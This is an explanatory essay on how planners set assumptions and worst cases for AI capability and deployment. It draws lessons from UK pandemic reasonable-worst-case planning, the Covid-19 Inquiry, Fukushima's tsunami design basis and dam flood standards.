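# Planning assumptions and worst-case scenarios for AI capability and deployment

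## What a planning assumption is and how it differs from a forecast

A planning assumption is a statement about the future that planners agree to treat as true so that they can make a plan, whether or not they think it is the most likely outcome. For example, a hospital might forecast that 40 emergency patients will probably arrive on a Saturday night, but staff for 60. It still expects 40, but has decided it should be able to cope with 60 because turning away 20 injured people would be far worse than paying a few nurses for a quiet shift.

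Governments, companies and AI developers have to prepare for AI systems whose abilities and speed of spread nobody can predict with much confidence. They cannot write a security standard or a law without assuming something about both. Disputes over what to assume easily turn into disputes over what will happen, because a planning assumption and a forecast can be worded the same way. "By 2028 the best systems will do a month of a programmer's work unaided" could be either one. Saying that this is unlikely is an objection to the forecast, but not necessarily to the planning assumption.

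### Forecasts, assumptions, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and it can be scored against what actually happens. If an analyst forecasts an average of 40 patients on a Saturday, with a 5 percent chance of more than 60, one Saturday with more than 60 does not refute the forecast. Twenty such Saturdays out of a hundred would, since the forecast implied about five. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. Anyone can issue a forecast without permission, and the forecaster's rank does not make it more accurate.

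A night with 35 patients does not show that the planning assumption of 60 was wrong, because the assumption is not a prediction. It can still be a poor choice, either because 60 cannot happen (ambulances may divert to another hospital once 45 patients have arrived) or because staffing for 60 takes too many nurses from the children's clinic. The analyst's 5 percent is the roster's probability of exceedance, the chance that events turn out worse than the level planned for. Someone who answers for the plan should decide whether 5 percent is tolerable. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101* (version 3, 2021), written for state and local planners, assigns the drafting to a planning team and the approval to a senior elected or appointed official. The official's formal announcement of the plan also records who may change it.

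A better forecast would not be enough to make this decision. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND point out that a 20 percent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change that chance. They add that two people can accept the same forecast and still act differently because they have different values, abilities and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security against innovation differently. Their model is defence planning, where military planners disagree about how probable a crisis over Taiwan is but work out a response without waiting for agreement. Forecasts are still useful to planners. Sarma and colleagues think some of the inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power, have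 real predictive value, and a hospital manager who ignored the analyst altogether would have no reason to pick 60 over 600.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. For the hospital, one scenario might be that a coach overturns on the ring road at eleven at night while two of the five surgeons are on leave. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for AI. It presents them as tools, not predictions, and does not estimate their likelihood. According to the report, the real future is likely to mix elements of several, so a different outcome in 2030 would not by itself refute any of them. A scenario fails if its parts do not fit together, or if it stays so close to what everyone already expects that it tests nothing. Anyone may write a scenario, but if several departments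 are to plan from the same set, somebody has to choose that set. The Government Office for Science offers its five as a shared baseline for the whole British government.

Scenarios and planning assumptions are easy to confuse because planners usually derive the assumptions from scenarios. As FEMA describes it, the planning team imagines how an incident would develop, from the first warning to collapsed buildings and lost services, and works out what the response would require. The team may start from the incident with the greatest impact, the most likely one, or a composite of several risks. From the coach crash scenario, for example, the hospital takes the assumption that it will receive 60 patients, 20 of them within the first hour, and puts that in its plan.

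A stress test examines how a plan, or a whole organisation, would fare if stated conditions came about. Its result is conditional, so if the hospital runs its roster against the coach crash and finds that the blood bank is empty by the 48th patient, that finding holds even if no coach ever overturns. It would be wrong only if the blood would have lasted in such a crash. The Government Office for Science built its scenarios for this use, so it left out any new intervention by the British government. A scenario that already included a policy could not be used to test that policy's effect. Whoever has to rely on the result should have the right to set the conditions. That may not be the plan's author, who could choose conditions that the plan survives. FEMA makes a milder version of this point when it describes planning teams that pause and bring in outside practitioners, who find it easier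 to challenge the assumptions.

### Tests for a planning assumption

Planners do not score assumptions against events, so they need another way to reject bad ones. The US armed forces set out criteria in JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for planning operations that involve more than one service. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a Small Wars Journal primer for military planners, gives the doctrine's definition of an assumption as a supposition about the present situation or the future that planners treat as true when they have no facts to go on. The doctrine requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

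On a plain reading, an assumption is "logical" if it follows from what the planners know and agrees with the plan's other assumptions. It is "realistic" if it could actually happen, which rules out both lurid fantasies and convenient assumptions, such as that every off-duty nurse will answer the phone. It is "essential" if the plan would change without it. A government that plans to protect its power grid from AI-assisted hackers has to assume something about how well widely available systems can hack, but not about whether those systems are conscious or how they will affect economic growth.

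An assumption does not have to be probable to meet the three criteria on this list. "Realistic" sets a minimum plausibility well below even odds, so a severe and fairly unlikely case can still pass. The criteria do not specify how far below even odds that minimum is. They also do not bind a commander absolutely, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount.

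The primer also distinguishes facts from assumptions. Facts are statements about the present, such as that the United States has an agreement with a certain country on the status of U.S. forces there, or that an adversary's doctrine provides for the early use of weapons of mass destruction. A statement that the adversary will actually use them early is an assumption. FEMA makes almost the same distinction. Its facts are verified items such as laws, terrain maps, population statistics and past disasters, and its assumptions are what planners accept as true where they have no facts.

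FEMA considers a plan adequate only if, among other things, its assumptions are valid. Nobody can verify next year's flood in advance, so in practice "valid" has to mean that knowledgeable reviewers have looked for a fact that contradicts the assumption and have not found one. FEMA lists inaccurate assumptions about hazards, resources and capabilities among the common mistakes of planning teams, and it wants community organisations to check what officials assume about how the public will behave and what it will need.

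FEMA also treats every assumption as temporary. Planners preparing for a flood assume where the water will overflow, how large an area it will cover and how fast it will rise, then replace these assumptions with measurements when the river floods. FEMA therefore separates the deliberate plan, which a team writes over weeks or months in calm conditions, from the incident plan, in which actual information replaces some or all of the assumptions. For particular hazards, it also asks for a description of how to manage if a key assumption fails, for example if the authorities lose contact with their senior decision-makers.

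Sometimes it is best to replace an assumption with facts. The District of Columbia's emergency management agency has each city agency describe in its own words the services it can deliver, the resources it needs and the gaps it knows of. FEMA reports that this reduces reliance on planning assumptions. For example, a planner who can ask the bus depot how many buses it has does not need to assume a number. AI planners can do less of this than they would like, because they most need to know about systems that do not exist yet.

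### What AI planners have to assume

The two quantities that matter most are capability, meaning what the best AI systems will be able to do, and deployment, meaning the use of AI systems in real work. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, so a system that no customer can buy may already be widely deployed among its developer's engineers. Deployment varies in breadth (how many organisations use the systems, and for how much of their work) and in autonomy (how much the systems do before a person checks).

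The same level of AI capability can be deployed in different ways. The Government Office for Science lists capability and adoption as separate uncertainties and places autonomy under adoption. Two of its five scenarios assume the same level of capability, with AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and labour markets adapt, while in Transformation Economy, firms push people out of most tasks and many lose their jobs. An employment ministry that made an assumption only about capability would not know which of these two scenarios to prepare for.

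Sarma and colleagues treat technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society as three separate things to forecast. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Some of that 69-year difference may come from how the questions were worded, but wording alone can move answers by only ten to fifteen years, which is a small part of the difference. Forecasts in general have moved earlier since the survey.

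To state a capability assumption precisely, planners need a unit, and the one they use most is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, publishes the best-known series, which covers mainly software work. The Government Office for Science puts the best systems of February 2026 at roughly 12 hours, meaning that they succeed about half the time on jobs that would take a skilled programmer 12 hours. Their success rate falls as jobs get longer. The system itself may take minutes or days to do a job that would take a person 12 hours.

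The Government Office for Science gives two cautions about time horizons. They are measured at a partial success rate, and no hospital would let a machine triage patients if it were right only half the time, so the horizon at a success rate employers would accept is shorter. They are also measured on particular kinds of task, and a system that can do half a day of programming may not be able to do half a day of nursing or negotiation. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable unit for a capability assumption but a poor one for a deployment assumption.

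A planner also needs to know the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a measure and having it ready. FEMA has emergency planners compare how fast a hazard arrives (days for a hurricane, possibly seconds for a chemical spill) with the time they need to warn and protect people. For AI, the comparison covers months and years. If an agency needs 18 months to recruit and train a team that can investigate AI-assisted attacks, the team will face the systems that exist 18 months from now, so a plan that describes today's systems will be out of date when the team starts work. A capability jump is a large gain in the best systems' capabilities during the lead time, so a longer lead time makes one more likely.

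Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. They define it as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If these forecasters are right, they conclude, governments would have to do much of their preparation drastically faster, or it would come too late. Planners can shorten the wait by agreeing on triggers, which are observable events that prompt a review or a change of plan. For example, the hospital might call in its reserve surgeon when the 45th patient arrives, but that works only if the surgeon can get there before the 60th.

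### Three ways of choosing

The hospital can base its assumption on records from years of Saturdays, but AI planners face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model that would produce them. Planners can still set an assumption in three main ways. They can prepare for one severe but plausible case, as the British government does with its "reasonable worst case". They can estimate the probability of each level of severity, the expense of preparing for it and the losses from being unprepared, and use those estimates to choose the level to plan for. Or they can write several scenarios without probabilities and compare strategies across them, looking for robust strategies, which do acceptably well in every scenario, and separating out contingent strategies, which make sense only if a particular assumption holds.

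## Planning for one reasonable worst case: the record in pandemics

The UK Cabinet Office compiles a reasonable worst case for every major risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. The 2025 register has 89 of these worst cases, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a note by BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners. The worst case for pandemic influenza has an unusually full public record because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry obtained the papers behind it and examined what planners did with them.

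A good reason to state one worst case for each risk is that it makes different risks comparable. A Treasury official cannot weigh floods against pandemics if one department describes an average flood and another describes an extreme pandemic.

A single reasonable worst case also gives everyone the same figures. If a hospital prepared for 50,000 deaths nationally and the council that runs the mortuary prepared for 500,000, their plans would not match. The Department of Health made this argument in its *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), which remained the government's pandemic strategy until March 2026. The department conceded that there was no right answer and that experts might disagree about the level to plan for, but it thought that local planners and central government should share one set of assumptions.

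Finally, planners who are given a number have to work out how much of everything they would need. A draft by the Cabinet Office and Department of Health, which the Inquiry published in 2023, in effect assumes that half of a population of 60 million falls ill. Between 1 and 4 percent of the sick, or up to 1.2 million people, need hospital care, and a quarter of those, or up to 300,000, need critical care. In the worst week, 6 to 7.2 million people fall ill. Planners who compare 300,000 with the number of critical care beds in the country can no longer assume that existing wards would cope.

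### How the influenza figure was built

The worst-case death toll is the product of two proportions, both of which the Department of Health drew from past pandemics and seasonal influenza. Up to 50 percent of the population would have symptoms, in one or more waves each lasting about 15 weeks, and up to 2.5 percent of those with symptoms would die if no treatment worked. The 50 percent figure reflects known patterns of spread. The 2.5 percent figure is the death rate of the 1918 pandemic, which the department puts at 2 to 3 percent. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics killed between 0.1 and 0.4 percent of the people who fell ill, and the 2009 pandemic killed less than 0.025 percent.

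For over a decade, the reasonable worst case for an influenza pandemic has assumed that half the population falls ill and 2.5 percent of those people die, which is 1.25 percent of the population. The published death totals have risen because the population figure has, not because anyone has come to think influenza more dangerous. The national risk assessments of 2014 and 2016 give 750,000 deaths in a population of 60 million, and the 2019 assessment gives 820,000 in 65.6 million. In *Module 1*, the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, its chair, Hallett (2024), applied the same proportions to the 2020 population of 67 million and got 837,500, which the 2025 register rounds to 840,000.

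All these totals assume no effective response to the disease. The 2016 entry, *Pandemic Influenza*, which the Inquiry has published, explains that the effect of countermeasures is hard to predict because it depends on the virus. It also warns that pandemics significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case are possible. There is no known link between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how severe it is, so a new virus could both spread easily and be severe.

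The Department of Health told local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, fewer than the full figure. It judged the combination of a very high attack rate (the share of people who fall ill) and a very severe disease to be relatively improbable, though it could not say how improbable. The deaths might occur within 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them within three. At the upper end, that would mean more than 50,000 additional deaths a week during those three weeks. Anything worse would need national support. The single worst case therefore came with a second, lower planning level, based on what local services could reasonably be expected to do.

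The figure could also mislead the people who had to use it. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3 percent chance of happening in any year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A minister could easily have concluded that 750,000 deaths had a 3 percent chance each year. Both numbers were defensible, but the 3 percent was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and one that killed 750,000 people would be much rarer. The pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, by Hallett's figures.

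### The objections of 2011

The government's modellers had doubts about the method nine years before Covid-19. On 4 March 2011 SPI-M, the committee that advised on modelling pandemic influenza, met members of the Blackett Group, which the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser had set up to look at planning for improbable, high-impact events. According to SPI-M (2011), those present thought the reasonable worst case was unnecessary for planning ahead of a pandemic.

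The main reason was that health services would stop working normally in credible pandemics well below the worst case. Whether a service is overloaded often depends on the number of cases per week rather than the total over the whole pandemic. A national total of 750,000 deaths does not help a hospital manager decide at what point to cancel routine operations.

SPI-M proposed that organisations plan for several levels of response instead. A hospital might begin with normal service, then cancel elective surgery, then reorganise its wards, and finally admit only selected patients while family doctors looked after most of the sick at home. The thresholds between levels would be based on analysis of local services, and the amount of preparation for each level would depend on its costs and benefits. For this, SPI-M wanted probability distributions for possible pandemics or, failing that, a standard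 set of scenarios, some worse than the existing worst case.

The committee did not think the worst case was too pessimistic. It did not rule out a more severe pandemic, and it advised keeping the 2.5 percent death rate if the government kept the method. Medicine had improved since 1918, but a severe pandemic would disrupt healthcare, and a future virus might cause worse illness than the 1918 virus had. Multiplying two severe proportions produced a relatively improbable total, but SPI-M doubted that more sophisticated modelling would lower it enough to matter for planning.

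It also declined to decide how much risk the country should accept. It said that if the assumptions needed another review, ministers should decide the acceptable level of risk with scientific guidance, because "this is not a scientific question".

Officials often rank risks by probability multiplied by impact, but the committee noted in a footnote to its conclusions that the probability and impact of pandemics may follow a power law. If, for example, a pandemic ten times as deadly were one-tenth as likely, the product would be the same at every level of severity, so officials could not use it to decide where to stop preparing. The committee suggested that decisions might have to rest directly on probability.

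The government published the record of the meeting in September 2011, according to its news item *Planning assumptions for pandemic influenza preparedness* (2011). Two months later the Department of Health issued its strategy, which kept the reasonable worst case. The department told planners to be flexible and to prepare for milder pandemics too, but the strategy included no scenario beyond the worst case.

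### The worst cases of 2020

By 3 March 2020 the secretariat of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, had a reasonable worst case for the new coronavirus. In *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions*, the SAGE secretariat (2020) compared it with the one for pandemic influenza.

| | Influenza worst case | Covid-19 worst case |
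|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 520,000 |
| Hospital patients | 1,312,000 | 4,198,000 |
| Patients in critical care (influenza) or on ventilation (Covid-19) | 328,000 | 781,000 |
| Hospital stay, ordinary patients | 6 days | 8 days |
| Hospital stay, critical care or ventilated patients | 10 days | 16 days |
| Medical countermeasures | Antivirals, antibiotics, later a vaccine | None |

The Covid-19 scenario has over a third fewer deaths than the influenza scenario but more than three times as many hospital patients. Multiplying patients by length of stay gives roughly 9 million days in hospital for influenza and 40 million for Covid-19. The two columns define a hospital patient slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but Covid-19 would still create far more demand for beds. A death toll may be enough to rank risks on a register, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many beds,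 ventilators or oxygen cylinders to have. Some of the Covid-19 figures were also missing. The secretariat wrote that the number of people who would need assessment by health services was unknown and that planners should use the influenza assumption.

The secretariat's figures imply about 52 million infections, or four in five people in the country. The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025 on political decisions during the pandemic, found that this prospect was already known in February 2020. It was also clear by then that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not handle a pandemic. The government still did not speed up its response, and the Inquiry called February a lost month. One plausible reason is that a worst-case figure has no action attached to it. A trigger agreed in advance, such as sustained spread in another European country, would have required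 ministers at least to decide whether to act.

At the end of July 2020 SAGE's modellers produced a new worst case to plan for the coming winter. It included about 85,000 deaths and, unlike the March version, assumed that the government would bring back restrictions. In October SAGE recorded that infections and hospital admissions in England had already exceeded it. Including countermeasures made the scenario more realistic, but also easier to exceed, because its severity now depended on ministers acting in time. An unmitigated worst case does not depend on when ministers act, but it leaves out the decisions they most need to make.

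The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* in May 2020 with five scenarios. Four combined a lower or higher rate of spread with a lower or higher severity, and the fifth was the agency's current best estimate. In the first edition, the share of people with symptoms who would die ranged from 0.2 to 1 percent, with 0.4 percent as the best estimate. Readers could see how far the severe scenarios lay from what the CDC expected, so they were less likely to mistake a planning assumption for a forecast. In 2009, the British format had led many people to mistake the reasonable worst case for the likely one.

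Planners who are given a best estimate may prepare for nothing else. The CDC's first best estimate, in May, implied that about 0.26 percent of infected people would die. By July the agency had raised this to 0.65 percent. A state that had used the May figure to size its hospitals and mortuaries would have had to start again within two months, with much more to change than a state that had used the severe scenarios.

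### What the Inquiry found

Hallett identified five flaws in British risk assessment before 2020, two of which bear directly on the use of a single worst case. One was that the government relied on influenza as the only scenario of pandemic size. The assessments also contained a scenario for other new infectious diseases, but its 2019 figures were 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties, compared with 820,000 deaths for influenza. Planners had no scenario in which a new virus other than influenza infected most of the country.

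The gap began with careful advice in 2013, when the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health, described another outbreak on the scale of SARS as probable. (SARS, a coronavirus, infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003.) The committee said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department made SARS the sole basis of its scenario, which Hallett calls a significant error. In effect, nobody planned for the outbreaks that the committee could not estimate.

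The choice of scenario affected which tools the government built. The 2019 scenario for new infectious diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, while the influenza scenario assumed that nothing would stop the spread. The government therefore planned contact tracing only for an outbreak with 2,000 casualties, and no scenario gave officials a reason to ask how it would work with two million. Hallett thinks that if officials had considered the two kinds of outbreak together, they would have had a scalable system for testing, tracing and isolating people.

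The other flaw was the neglect of prevention. Hancock told the Inquiry that the government had a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effects of a pandemic but none for preventing them, and he considered this a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He said too little thought had gone into stopping a pandemic, but it was also sensible to plan for when everything else had failed. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced the failure to the worst case itself, because it described an epidemic that almost nobody tried to slow.

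Leaving out countermeasures is a reasonable way to estimate how many beds a severe epidemic would fill, but this assumption had come to look like a fact about pandemics. The Department of Health also stated separately that it would not be possible to stop the spread of pandemic influenza. That may well be right for influenza, because people fall ill only one to four days after infection, which leaves contact tracers very little time. But a virus with a longer incubation period is not necessarily as hard to slow. The 2011 strategy was supposed to be adaptable to such viruses, but it contained nothing on suppressing an epidemic and little consideration of compulsory restrictions.

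Mark Walport, then the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, had already given this warning in October 2013, when he wrote to the prime minister that a good risk register should drive thinking about how to prevent risks. He found that the government used its register fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but inconsistently for prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014.

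Hallett recommended that the British governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and instead assess a wider range of scenarios, covering different risks and different severities of each. She also wanted every assessment to consider prevention, how one emergency can cause another, the effects on vulnerable people and what the country is able to do.

### Was the method at fault?

A defender of the single worst case could accept nearly all these findings and still keep the method. The influenza case was not too mild, since it had 300,000 more deaths than the first worst case for Covid-19. On this view, the government chose the wrong pathogen and then failed to write a strategy for stopping an epidemic. It could have corrected both mistakes without giving up reasonable worst cases, for instance by adding a coronavirus scenario and telling the health department to plan for containment.

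The government also never told planners to consider only the worst case. Its guidance *Pandemic flu* gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 additional deaths, and the 2011 strategy asked for plans that could adapt to many scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that nobody can plan for everything that might happen. The system was meant to use risk assessment to identify capabilities and then adapt them quickly to events. She thought planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff time than her secretariat had.

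The defence is convincing about prevention. Five worst cases that all left out countermeasures would have been no more likely than one to prompt anyone to build a tracing system. Hancock criticised the assumption that no countermeasure would work, which a government can make however many scenarios it plans for.

The argument for a single worst case is much less convincing when applied to the choice of pathogen. If each type of risk gets one case, planners have to guess which version of the risk will represent the rest, and in 2013 the experts said they could not estimate a large outbreak of anything but influenza. Several scenarios would have reduced the reliance on that guess. The range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths did not, because it varied only the severity of influenza. The general instruction to be flexible did not help much either, and the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy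 when Covid-19 arrived.

Hammond's point about staff time is still serious, and Hallett accepts that only elected politicians can decide how much to spend on preparing. But a second scenario need not be as detailed as the first. Even a one-page coronavirus scenario would have led planners to ask what contact tracers would do after the first few thousand infections.

### Scenarios by route of transmission

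UK planners have since moved away from planning for a single type of pandemic. The 2022 National Security Risk Assessment introduced more generic pandemic scenarios, and officials increasingly sort diseases by how they spread. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) commits the four UK governments to preparing for five main routes of transmission. These are respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and vector-borne (through a living carrier such as a mosquito).

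Sorting scenarios by route of transmission links each one to measures that might work. Masks and ventilation may slow a respiratory virus but are useless against one that mosquitoes carry. Planners who start from the route have to ask at once how to interrupt it. They could skip that question when they planned for the old influenza case.

Planners have nonetheless kept the reasonable worst case and, in effect, applied it more often. The Cabinet Office still bases the pandemic entry in its register on an influenza-like illness and leaves out any successful intervention, and it adds variations for other pathogens and routes of transmission. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) contains a reasonable worst case for every risk it covers over the next five years. It groups these risks under seven themes, which include several routes of transmission.

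The share of sick people who go to hospital is also unchanged. DHSC cites the 2025 register's worst case as half the population ill, 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 dead. For a population of 67 million, this means that 4 percent of the sick go to hospital, the same proportion as in the 2011 influenza plan. In the SAGE secretariat's worst case for Covid-19 it was 13 percent, an early estimate that was made with little data and may have been too high. But anyone who plans hospital capacity from the register's main entry, without looking at the variations, is still using the rate assumed for influenza.

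### What the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out

These assessments included only scenarios that met a minimum likelihood. Hallett records that in 2014 and 2016 the Cabinet Office left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 it excluded those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. The annual minimum hardly changed, from about 1 in 100,000 under the earlier rule to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 under the later one.

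A coronavirus pandemic was left out because planners grouped similar risks and used one scenario to represent each group. The threshold for inclusion was too low to explain the omission. SARS had appeared in 2002 and MERS, another deadly coronavirus, in 2012. Hallett concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable, and rejected the claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation.

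A likelihood floor is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, advised against using likelihood as the main way to set priorities because it is often difficult to assess with confidence. The Academy preferred to start from a risk's impact and the country's preparedness. The problem is especially severe for AI planners, who don't have a century of past cases from which to estimate a likelihood such as 3 percent.

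The time limit matters more for AI than it did for pandemics. If a pandemic is about as likely in one year as in the next, it makes little difference whether an assessment looks two years ahead or five, but the choice matters a great deal if the risk is growing. An AI system that could disable a power grid might be very unlikely within two years but quite likely within five. A two-year assessment would then give that risk a low score or leave it out, even if protecting the grid took four years. Before 2019 the government had a separate security assessment that looked 20 years ahead, but it merged this with the domestic assessment, and the merged version selected risks by their likelihood over one to two years. The 2023 register assessed malicious risks, such as attacks, over two years and other risks over five.

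That register listed AI among the chronic risks, which weaken a country gradually, rather than the acute risks, which each have a reasonable worst case. Other entries, such as a cyber attack on infrastructure, could still cover some sudden harms from AI. But the chronic category has no figure comparable to the 300,000 critical care patients, so a department cannot use it to work out how many investigators or spare transformers it would need. To plan for a severe AI case, a department must write its own or adapt one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, which do not include likelihoods.

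## How engineers and bank supervisors fix a worst case

A department that has to write its own severe AI case can learn from nuclear engineers, dam engineers and bank supervisors, who have set worst cases for decades. By law, a company has to show that its reactor, dam or balance sheet would survive the worst case, and a regulator can penalise it if it can't. In each field it matters who sets the worst case, what rule they use, what the owner has to prove, and what happens when events turn out worse than planned for.

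### Nuclear plants

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a list of accidents and natural hazards. The glossary of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines a *design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a plant must survive without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. Engineers assume that the accident happens, for example that a large cooling pipe breaks, and then calculate whether the backup pumps would keep the fuel from overheating. The operator does the calculation, and the regulator accepts or rejects it.

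The NRC uses the term "beyond design-basis accidents" for accidents that are possible but that designers judge too unlikely to design for fully. Engineers still analyse them to learn what a plant could take, but they don't have to build the plant to withstand them. What a plant must withstand therefore depends on which accidents the designers judge too unlikely.

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's east coast, set their worst case much too low. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the original design assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres above sea level, the height of the water at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The designers had no records of tsunamis at the site itself, and they took the lack of evidence for nearby earthquakes as support for the low figure. Earthquakes of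 about magnitude 9 had struck Chile and Alaska, in similar geological settings on the Pacific rim, but Japanese scientists did not think one was credible off Fukushima.

TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, revised the estimate several times, although no regulation required it to. In 2009 it arrived at 6.1 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that assumed no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the part of the Japan Trench opposite the plant. TEPCO raised some pump motors in response. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation without that assumption, placing a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. The resulting wave would run up to around 15 metres and flood the main buildings.

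TEPCO and the regulator decided that the result needed more study, and the electricity companies asked the civil engineers to review the models. The review was unfinished when the tsunami struck on 11 March 2011. The seawalls could stop a 5.5-metre wave, but the largest wave reached 14 or 15 metres.

In TEPCO's defence, the trial calculation used a new and unsettled model, and no company can rebuild a plant for every alarming estimate. But even without building a 15-metre wall, TEPCO could have done much more than raise a few motors, such as putting the emergency generators and their switchgear in watertight rooms or on higher ground. The plant had even had a warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour into the room housing one reactor's emergency power system.

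The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and after the flood only one still supplied power. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the wrecked seawater pumps, and it stood in a separate building on higher ground. Two other air-cooled generators seem to have escaped the water, but their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. Operators used the working generator to save reactors 5 and 6, but the fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

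Nuclear engineers use defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. At Fukushima, a single flood defeated the first three layers together. The plant could in principle go eight hours on batteries alone, but in three of the reactor units the water disabled them within about 15 minutes. The operators had no procedure for losing the batteries as well as mains and generator power. The IAEA found that earlier safety studies had left out flooding as a common cause of failure, so they had counted several layers as independent when all of them depended on dry basements.

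The shaking on 11 March was also stronger than the designers had assumed, yet the IAEA found no sign that it damaged the main safety systems. Japanese engineers had built in generous margins for earthquakes but nothing comparable for floods. An underestimated worst case need not lead to disaster if the design has enough margin above it.

After Fukushima, American regulators required nuclear plants to plan for the loss of a function, whatever the cause. *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires operators to assume that a plant has lost all AC power and its normal means of getting rid of heat. They must have a strategy for keeping the reactor and the spent fuel cool, and for bringing in outside help for as long as they need it. They can write this strategy without estimating how high a wave could be.

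Operators still need such an estimate to protect the backup equipment, and the NRC's commissioners disagreed about what to base it on. They approved the rule in January 2019 by three votes to two, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The rule requires protection only against hazards of the size assumed in the plant's original design, while the dissenters wanted operators to use newer flood and earthquake data. In a statement published by the NRC, one commissioner recalled that the agency and the industry had spent years re-estimating these hazards so that the backup generators, pumps and hoses could withstand them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, claimed in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* that roughly two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design.

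The majority replied that the NRC was already dealing with the new hazards plant by plant. The industry's trade body pointed to more than $4 billion of added equipment. Inspectors may well close the gap at individual plants, but the dissenters were right about the rule. A flood large enough to disable the main cooling system could also disable pumps protected only against a smaller flood, which is too close to what happened in Fukushima's basements.

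The line between design-basis and beyond-design-basis events may now move. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a sweeping overhaul of reactor licensing. Its presentation *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* includes new definitions of both kinds of event, under a heading that refers to data-backed thresholds. The classification would then presumably depend less on a designer's judgment that an event is too unlikely to design for.

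### Dams

Dam engineers have tried to avoid judging likelihood by estimating what is physically possible. They calculate the probable maximum flood, which is the largest flood that could reasonably result from the worst combination of weather and ground conditions in a river's catchment. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere often require large dams to withstand this flood if many people live downstream.

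Hydrologists usually begin with the largest storms on record in the region and work out how much worse each could have been. Suppose a storm dropped 400 millimetres of rain when the air held 50 millimetres of water. If the air there could hold up to 60 millimetres at that time of year, they multiply the rainfall by 60/50 and get 480 millimetres. They then move the storm on the map to the dam's catchment, adjust for mountains and distance from the sea, and do the same with the other storms. The highest values become the probable maximum precipitation. They run this rain through a model of the catchment, assuming the soil is already soaked and perhaps that snow is melting on the hills, to find how fast water would reach the reservoir.

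The dam's owner must show that the reservoir and spillway can handle that flow without water pouring over the top, which can wash away an earth dam within hours. For anything worse, the owner keeps an emergency plan with maps of the land that would flood and steps for warning the people who live there.

The probable maximum flood has no probability attached, despite its name. Hydrologists use a different calculation to estimate a flood with a stated yearly probability. They fit a statistical curve to the highest flow in each year of the record and read off, for example, the flow with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. People call this the 100-year flood, although the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40 percent. Dutch engineers use probabilities of this general kind to set the height of their dikes.

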